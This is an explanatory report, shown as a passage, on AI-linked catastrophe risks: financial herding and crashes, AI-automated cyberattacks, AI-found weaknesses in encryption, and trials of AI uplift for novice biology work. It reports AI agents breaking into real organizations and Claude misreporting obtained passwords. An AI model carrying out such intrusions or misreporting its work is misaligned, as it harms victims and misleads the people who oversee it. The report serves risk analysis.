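Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that the next flash crashes may come less from faulty code like Knight's than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. Some AI-based funds already rebalance much faster than traditional ones. But he also wrote that AI makes trading cheaper and easier in normal times, and that well-governed systems could make decisions more diverse. He advised regulators not to favour a short list of approved AI suppliers, since that would push firms towards the same models.

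This danger is still mostly in the future. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found in July that trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and seldom let them trade alone. That could change if the systems begin to outperform older models in tests. The Bank is running simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios, to learn what makes them herd. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament about its tests in April, when it rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

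Attacks on banks worried the authorities more. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, called cyber risk the most immediate concern about the newest models. The summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, a letter by Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England (2026), adds that such attacks could undermine confidence across the market.

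Banks share software, cloud services and payment networks, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, therefore worry less about new types of attack than about how far and fast a familiar one could spread. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes what might follow. Payments could stop, lenders and customers could lose confidence, and banks could run short of cash, with some selling assets at whatever price they can get, as in an ordinary bank run.

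The IMF also named two things that were holding this back in May: limited access to the strongest models, and specialized financial software that outsiders find hard to target. It expected both to weaken quickly. The Bank of England's July report describes three scenarios. In the worst, attackers get the strongest models before banks adapt, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement. Even in the best, banks have to repair software so often that the repairs cause outages. The Bank gave no probabilities for the scenarios.

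### A crash caused by the AI boom itself

AI could also be involved in a financial crisis without any AI system making a decision. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies and may conclude that they paid too much. By June 2026 AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, which accounts for around half the value of the world's shares. About a quarter of global share value therefore depended on one industry's prospects.

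Part of this scenario occurred in November 2026, when the shares of AI-related companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) attributes the fall to investors reassessing the scale, pace and cost of AI investment. Some hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money made the fall worse by selling to reduce their debts. The Bank also saw evidence in recent swings in South Korean shares that funds built to magnify a market's moves can deepen a fall, because they sell as prices drop. But the damage to other markets was limited.

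The Bank was more worried about the borrowing behind the boom, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of the world total for companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this would be more than double the 2025 amount. The borrowing is circular when a technology company invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the investor's products. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that such deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

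In July the Bank of England had modelled a severe version in which American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, companies pay 3.5 percentage points more to borrow, and British output drops by 2.2 percentage points. That drop is worth about £65 billion if it lasts a year, in an economy of roughly £3 trillion. British banks had passed tests based on worse conditions. But the Bank assumed that government bond markets would keep working, and said the consequences could have been more significant otherwise.

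Taken literally, the test for AI causation covers such a crash, since without AI there would have been no boom to end. By the same reasoning, the internet caused the dot-com crash of 2000–2002, in which the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value, but that crash wasn't evidence that websites are dangerous. The financial pathway runs from an AI system to a harm, whereas this kind of crash only requires investors to be disappointed. Some catalogues use a looser definition. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks Linked to AI Sector* (2026), an entry on a warning about borrowing and high share prices. A forecaster who counts the investment crash as an AI catastrophe will think a financial disaster much more likely to come first than one who does not, even if they agree about what AI systems can do.

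A case with mixed causes would be harder to judge. Suppose disappointing profits alone would have cut share prices by 20%, but AI traders following similar models turn that into a 40% fall that bankrupts several banks. The bankruptcies pass the test because the banks would have survived if the AI traders had not deepened the fall.

### Why fast losses often reverse, and when they do not

A lasting financial catastrophe depends mainly on a weakness that existed before the shock. The flash crash and the hoax wiped out far more value on paper than the run on Silicon Valley Bank, but prices recovered because the prospects of the companies affected had not changed. The bank had already lost money on its bonds, and the run exposed the loss. AI can make a fall faster and deeper, but whether the loss lasts depends more on how much people have borrowed and what their assets are worth.

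Financial failures spread much faster than people can decide what to do, but automatic safeguards can sometimes act quickly enough, as the five-second pause showed. Once a failure starts, it is easy to detect because prices and withdrawals are visible almost at once. Earlier warning signs are easier to miss, as Knight's staff missed the ones in their emails.

Finding the cause can take much longer. Five years after the flash crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-speed traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. Investigators of the flash crash had a complete record of the trades.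 After a crash involving AI, they would also have to establish why each model sold and whether an older program would have done the same. Adrian notes that opaque models make this harder.

Recovery depends on records too. Exchanges can cancel trades and insurers can repay depositors only if they know who owned what. If an attack corrupted a large bank's accounts, the authorities would have money to pay out but no reliable list of whom to pay. Breeden has asked whether banks need an equivalent of deposit insurance for this situation, such as the ability to rebuild core systems from nothing or an arrangement, like the one Ukraine set up in 2022, for one bank to take over another's basic services.

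## Has AI removed the limits on cyberattacks?

An attack that left a bank unable to determine who owned what would start as a cyberattack, and banks are only one possible target. People have been breaking into computers for decades, so past losses are a useful guide to how much damage cyberattacks can do. The four events below happened without any known help from AI.

| Event | Spread | Loss | Time to recover |
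|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, 23 December 2015 | Three regional electricity companies | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours |
| Ukraine's power grid, 17 December 2016 | One substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | Computers in about 65 countries | More than $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its network |
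| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | About a week for most machines |

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attack first struck companies that used a common Ukrainian accounting program, then spread through multinationals' own networks. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its loss at up to $300 million.

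The CrowdStrike outage was an accident. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that made their computers crash and fail to restart. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The loss in the table is an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix. It leaves out Microsoft and every company outside the Fortune 500, so the worldwide total was higher.

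The attacks on Ukraine's grid were carefully planned but did far less damage than the CrowdStrike mistake. The intruders had been inside the electricity companies' networks for at least six months before they turned off the power in 2015. Staff then drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand. Researchers at the security company Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried to damage equipment, which could have kept the power off for much longer, but that this part of the attack failed.

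The grid attacks belong on the second level of physical actuation because the attackers gave commands to connected machines. The two events that cost billions were on the lowest level. Even NotPetya cost only a tenth of the expert study's $100 billion threshold. That was ten times the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, although a court might not count lost sales as property losses.

### What used to limit attackers

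A shortage of skilled people limited cyberattacks. An intruder has to make many small decisions about an unfamiliar network, so a group with ten good hackers could pursue only a few difficult targets at once.

Attackers also needed a way in. Many rely on flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the system's owner has not yet patched. Flaws that nobody else knows about are more valuable, because no patch exists. Brokers have publicly offered more than $1 million for a new flaw in a popular phone, which suggests how hard such flaws were to find.

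Getting in does not by itself cause a disaster. To do lasting damage, an attacker has to reach something the victim cannot do without, and then destroy it in a way the victim cannot quickly reverse. Backups and manual controls make that harder. (Rid's argument that code can kill only through a dangerous machine is about an especially demanding version of this step.)

AI has affected these limits to very different degrees.

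### One hacker and 1,200 websites

The need for skilled labour has fallen the most. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organizations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and somebody still had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

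Less than a year later, one person could attack far more targets. Starting on 25 September 2026, a hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. Running the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful breach, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). Each attempt cost only about $4, so the attacker could afford to fail about 11 times out of 12.

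Satter (2026) wrote in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, the Reuters report that revealed the campaign, that the hacker "did almost none of the work". The campaign came very close to a fully automated attack, which nobody had reported by the end of 2025. It also resembles the cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight that the Californian and New York laws describe, but there is no sign that the harm came anywhere near the laws' thresholds. The targets were mainly online stores, and Reuters could not determine whether the intruders had stolen any data (EconoTimes, *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies*, 2026).

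Governments were seeing similar attacks on more important targets. On 1 December the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to defending against them. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that CISA had already responded to many incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Switzerland had just confirmed its first intrusions aided by an AI agent. Italy's cybersecurity agency had seen agents take over large numbers of systems within hours, and said that less experienced attackers were gaining a reach that used to require skill.

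The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which warned of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on several critical sectors since at least October. (An executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) But the bureau did not name the victims or announce any arrests, as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so outsiders cannot judge from the warning how much harm the attacks did.

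According to the text of an earlier FBI alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The alert also described a set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

Labour still limits cyberattacks a little. Otto quotes Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint, who says that criminals can get the software free but are still working out how to run it, and that some offer to work unpaid to learn. He expects the next change to come if someone rents out the whole service, as gangs such as Qilin already do with ransomware.

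### Finding a flaw and using it

AI has also made it easier to use a flaw once somebody has found it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so they could repair their own software first. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion without human help. Earlier models had often failed at long sequences of steps.

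Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded in June that Mythos was a real advance in turning known flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding new flaws.

In a near miss in August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif used an advanced OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. The flaw had been there for more than a decade, and an attacker could have used it to take full control of a site and its data. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) explains that the flaw was in the core of PHP, so every site that used PHP was vulnerable until somebody updated it.

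Calif privately told the nonprofit that manages PHP about the flaw, but word leaked before the patches were ready. Jacobson cites Amazon Web Services officials who saw hackers "broadly" trying to exploit it, and a news report that the hackers had a four-day head start. When the patches came out on 21 October, governments and companies around the world rushed to install them, and some government websites went offline as a precaution. The next day, CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reported that researchers had identified the weakness "before hackers could exploit it", which fairly describes the situation in August but not in the days before the patches.

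None of these accounts describes losses close to NotPetya's. The outcome might have been worse if a criminal or a hostile government had found the flaw first, since defenders would not have had two months to prepare.

The PHP discovery doesn't overturn Epoch AI's conclusion, because one find by a professional researcher cannot show how much AI speeds up the search for flaws. But the risk of catastrophe depends less on the average speed of that search than on whether AI ever finds a flaw in software that most of the world uses, as it did with PHP.

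### Access without lasting damage

AI has done the least to remove the third limit. In most of the 2026 incidents, intruders looked around, stole data or took modest sums. Forlini describes an autonomous attack in October on OpenCode, a platform for writing software with AI. The attack reached the accounts of 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. Even a million losses of that size would total only $1.7 billion.

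Some of the thefts were more serious. Otto reports that recent breaches at the CIA and the US Treasury involved the same kind of automated attack. But both institutions kept operating. Even the attack on France's blood service, which reached important equipment, destroyed no plasma.

The lack of destruction may partly reflect what attackers want. A thief who hopes to sell data or collect a ransom has little reason to ruin a company for good, whereas NotPetya's makers apparently wanted to. Deleting files is not obviously harder than copying them, so a government at war might use the same access to do much more damage, and we could not have predicted that from the record of criminal attacks.

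### How many breaches make a catastrophe

Large numbers of ordinary breaches could in principle add up to a catastrophe. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. IBM sells security products, and its figures come from 602 organizations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so they are only a rough guide. Using its average, the number of breaches needed to reach the experts' threshold is

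$100 billion / $6 million ≈ 16,700.

The $1 billion threshold in the state laws needs only about 167.

Neither number would be expensive for the attacker. At $50 each, 16,700 successful breaches would cost $835,000. If one attempt in 12 worked, the agents would have to try about 200,000 targets. But the average cost of $50 and the average loss of $6 million should not be combined, because a break-in that costs $50 is probably at a small or badly defended site, and few such victims would lose $6 million. If the roughly 100 companies breached in the September campaign had each lost that much, the total would have been $600 million, and nobody has reported losses close to that.

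How much of the cost to attribute to AI depends on whether the breach would have happened without it. If it would not have, all $6 million counts. If the attackers would have got in anyway and AI only made the breach costlier, the extra cost is about $1 million, and it would take around 99,000 breaches to reach $100 billion. We can't tell from IBM's averages which case is more common. Even the extra cost may not be due to AI, since attackers could be using AI against richer targets.

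If unconnected criminals carried out the 16,700 breaches, the result would be accumulated harm. To count as a single event, the breaches would have to come from one campaign that continued through thousands of break-ins while the authorities tried to stop it. A single failure that hits thousands of organizations at once is much more plausible.

Suppose that 20,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a cyber disaster that costs $6 million. If their risks are independent, about 200 companies suffer one in a typical year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The number is almost always between 150 and 250, so the total never comes close to $100 billion.

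Now suppose that all 20,000 depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and taking every customer down with it. The average annual loss is still $1.2 billion. But in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year the companies lose $120 billion together. Someone who looked only at average losses would see no difference between these two worlds. (Insurers, whose loss scenarios belong with the forecasts, have to plan for the second.)

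NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage were correlated failures of this kind, the first through an accounting program and the second through a security product. AI-enabled attackers have already tried to reach many organizations through a shared supplier. The FBI text in Hays Post describes a break-in affecting a cloud backup service, after which the intruders tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organizations further down the supply chain. A backup service is a worrying target because its customers rely on it to recover from other attacks.

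### Weaknesses in encryption

The mathematics behind encryption may be the most widely shared dependency. Encryption protects messages, payments and software updates by relying on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. For most of these problems, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. If an AI system found a fast method for one of them, every product that relied on that problem would be exposed at once, even if its programmers had made no mistakes.

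The result that started the scare poses no practical danger at present. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a set of AI-assisted findings with outside cryptographers, and published them on the 30th. The findings concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which are the basis of several new encryption standards. Cryptographers designed these "post-quantum" standards to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The main finding was a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematical problems behind these standards.

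CIRG, an independent group of cryptographers, assessed the result the same day. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it concluded that the new method would take vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits, would not be nearly enough to break the weakest versions. The method would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

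The result still matters because of how the number of steps grows. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n* and a new one takes *n*²⁰. (The real formulas are more complicated.) At *n* = 100, the old attack needs about 10³⁰ steps and the new one 10⁴⁰, so the new one is about ten billion times slower. At *n* = 1,000, the old attack needs about 10³⁰¹ steps and the new one only 10⁶⁰. An attack that is useless at today's sizes can therefore mean that making the problem bigger will protect us less than we thought. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, and asked standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

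A more serious disclosure came two days later, on 2 December. In a joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The three US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined them in calling for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

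The agencies did not say which encryption was affected, so people guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a privacy and security researcher's account of that week, stresses that many readers were confusing the private discoveries with the published work on lattices. Some well-connected experts suggested that very common encryption methods were at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

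On 5 December the companies confirmed part of the story. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that tests of unreleased models had led each company independently to weaknesses in certain encryption methods on which internet security depends. These lie in the mathematics itself, have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and leave the new standards unaffected. The companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public. But they now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests they do not expect the weaknesses to remain harmless for long.

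Unlike a break-in, this kind of digital danger exists even if nobody has attacked anything, because anyone who learns or rediscovers the method might be able to use it. The OECD's database of AI incidents recorded an earlier example in July, in *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), although no working system had been compromised. Such cases fit Bostrom's term "information hazard", which he used for harm that comes from spreading true information. Because the information is true, they fall outside the strict sense of "informational".

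Recovery would be slow and incomplete. The US government's deadlines, set in June, run from 2030 to 2035. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later; new encryption cannot protect what they have already copied.

Replacing the old encryption too quickly is also risky. Soghoian worries about a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, without the years of planning and testing, in which important systems go down during the change. The result could resemble the CrowdStrike outage. An AI's mathematical discovery would then have led to a disaster without any attacker using it. The disaster would probably also pass the test for AI causation, if nobody would have rushed the upgrade without the discovery.

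### The case that established defences still work

Many security specialists think predictions of an AI cyber catastrophe are exaggerated. The debate intensified after AI agents from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, got onto the open internet and hacked real organizations in 2026.

In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that Amodei's prediction of agents taking over the internet was "not a credible warning". He objects that Amodei had not explained how a swarm of agents would break into so many systems, stay in them and avoid the police. The article also quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who takes the incidents seriously but rejects the idea that hacking many things means controlling everything. Another sceptic it quotes,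 Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, points to practical measures such as monitoring agents and limiting what they can do.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance that one of the most capable models could copy itself to ordinary computers and run there, because such models run only on extremely expensive machines in data centres. That is a good reply to the fear of a runaway model that nobody can shut down. It is less reassuring about people who misuse AI, because they can rent access to a model or download a weaker one. The September hacker used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and didn't need to steal either.

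CISA's guidance gives the sceptics better support. The agency said the automated attacks use the same tactics and exploit the same vulnerabilities as before, only faster and against more organizations. If so, defences that stopped the old attacks should stop many of the new ones. In IBM's data, breaches cost companies that used AI and automation in their security work almost $2 million less on average. Those companies may also have been better run in other ways, so the tools might not account for the whole difference.

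Many organizations do not use the defences that work, which weakens this argument. More than half of the organizations in the IBM study used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage known vulnerabilities. Canada's government said at the end of November that it might have to take some public web pages offline while it installed patches.

AI safeguards can also hinder defenders. When an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company's staff first turned to a closed model, which refused to help because of its safeguards against hacking. They then used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Forlini reports, and so benefited from the openness that worries Amodei.

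On balance, the sceptics are right that nobody has shown how AI would take over the internet, and the evidence from 2026 fits their view that ordinary precautions prevent most serious harm. Their argument applies less well to the PHP flaw, because a site could follow all the usual advice and still be vulnerable until a patch existed. It applies even less to a weakness in the mathematics of encryption.

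### What limits the damage now

An attacker's main difficulty is now causing damage that is both widespread and hard to reverse, rather than breaking in. AI has made it easy to carry out many break-ins, but ordinary ones seldom do enough damage to amount to a catastrophe. An attacker who wants to cause $100 billion of damage needs a weakness that thousands of organizations share, and must exploit it before those organizations can fix it. AI's ability to find such weaknesses is therefore more worrying than the number of websites it can break into. The same ability also helps defenders, who can fix a weakness if they find it first and keep it secret.

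Damage can now spread faster than people can respond. When an attacker gets from first contact to high-level access in three hours, a security team has little time to meet, let alone patch anything. Constantin (2026) of The Next Web reports that the FBI wants organizations to contain such attacks automatically and to require a person's approval for payments. Recovery can take much longer than stopping the cause. In the CrowdStrike outage, the company withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to restart their machines. Encryption is the slowest to repair, since a working attack could spread in hours while replacing the encryption takes years.

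Victims of a cyberattack notice at once when their computers stop working, though they may not know why. Widespread outages in the United States in the autumn of 2026 raised fears of an attack, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults, according to Skinner. Quiet theft is harder to spot; the intruders in Ukraine went unnoticed for months. But a security researcher watched the September campaign as it happened, which suggests that attacks on this scale are difficult to hide.

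An attacker who could read encrypted messages and kept that ability secret would be the hardest to detect. The victims' computers would work normally, and their messages would still arrive. Investigators might learn of the attack only when the attacker acted on something in the messages, and even then they would have to rule out a spy, a stolen password and a careless employee before suspecting that someone had broken the mathematics behind the encryption.

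## How much does laboratory work still hold back a biological attack?

A hacker whose attack fails can change the code and try again within seconds. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to handle living material, wait to see whether each attempt worked, and often start again without knowing what went wrong. According to the limiting-step argument, this physical work kept an attacker's chances low however good the AI's instructions were. Whether it still does depends on how hard the work is and how much of that difficulty AI can remove.

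### A rich cult and a few letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside any government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a group willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried repeatedly to spread two agents in the Tokyo area. As far as anyone knows, it did not make anyone ill, even though some members accidentally exposed themselves.

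The cult's chemical weapons did kill people, including on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed jailed members, explained the difference in GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult's leader decided instead that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

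In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) also stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained anything dangerous, and would have failed at later steps if it had. But he blames its bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might have got further.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later said that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one person with decades of experience and access to such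 a laboratory carried out an attack that a rich cult could not. An AI system might supply some of that experience, but it would not give an attacker access to the laboratory.

The 22 victims were fewer than half the number the Californian and New York laws require for a catastrophe. The damage may have met their financial threshold, since one FBI estimate put the total at more than $1 billion. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so infections were limited to the people the letters had exposed.

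### What happened when novices tried

AI models overtook most specialists on written questions in early 2025. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps novices with written and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a test of 57 people without biology training, 47 of whom had a background in science or engineering, on eight sets of these tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

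*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial in which novices did laboratory work by hand. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them science students, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three "core" tasks represented stages in building a virus from scratch. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

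The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a harmful one is still possible. The AI group did better at 16 of the 17 smaller steps, which suggests that AI helped modestly.

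The results for the core tasks provide a real example of steps that are not independent:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| All three, if the tasks were independent | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| All three, in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The fourth row multiplies the three rates above it. In the internet group, the share of people who actually completed all three tasks was more than five times that product, because those who managed one task tended to manage the others. About nine people in that group completed the third task, and five completed all three. With so few successes the exact ratio is unreliable, but it shows that multiplying average success rates can underestimate the danger. A few novices could do all three tasks without AI, and the mid-2025 models did not noticeably increase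 their number.

This surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction for the AI group was 27%. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while forecasters with a record of accurate predictions predicted 16%.

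Both the written tests and the laboratory trial included o3, so an older model in the laboratory cannot explain the gap between their results. A written question usually contains the relevant facts and requires one answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, judge whether the advice makes sense, carry it out by hand, and then do the same for the next problem. METR adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. A determined attacker could spend longer learning, so the trial may underestimate how much the models could help such a person.

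### Is the problem in the hands or in the advice?

People who expect laboratory work to remain a barrier often appeal to tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to put into words. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces a leading defender of this view, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University who has argued that missing tacit knowledge and poor organization have held back both states and terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo's failure fits this account, and the trial seems to fit it too.

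Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that some dangerous outcomes do not require it. They also point out that basic competence is common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

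The trial is some evidence against this argument, because about 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks even though they had eight weeks, a laboratory and all the materials they needed. However, they also had to choose their own methods with minimal instructions, so poor planning as well as poor laboratory skills could have caused their failures.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate planning errors from a lack of hands-on skill. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the second core task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having made the right choice at an early planning step, done entirely at a computer. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the models had often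 given wrong advice, and the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% finished the task.

This shifts some of the blame from poor laboratory skills to bad advice, but not all of it, since seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case correcting everyone else's plans would not have produced the same success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues note that those with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway.

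Their most important finding is that newer models no longer make the mistakes that misled the participants and cope better with poorly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial is repeated with current models, but that is still a prediction. After seeing the trial's results but before the reanalysis, respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey expected the AI group's success rate to rise only to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

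Other trials do little to settle the question. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot they ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They think the main barrier for untrained people is often skill rather than knowledge, but their ten participants were too few to measure what AI added. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of Beam, a newer model. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The developers concluded that neither offered material help. But the trial involved no laboratory work, had too small a sample for statistical significance, and compared the two models with each other rather than with the internet.

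Better evidence is slow to gather. METR says that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. Active Site tested only whether AI can make a beginner competent, but if the FBI was right about the 2001 letters, someone who is already competent may be more worrying. METR also wants researchers to start designing studies of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

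### People who already have a laboratory

In 2026, several events drew attention to trained scientists. In August, a team at Stanford reported using AI to design a virus unlike any found in nature. The work was aimed at bacteria, not people, and Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that it could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. Some scientists feared that others could misuse the technique.

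Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued that there was still time to build several layers of defence before AI's biological abilities became "undeniably advanced". Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, described research moving faster than regulation. Neither conclusion depends on anyone being able to design a human pandemic virus today.

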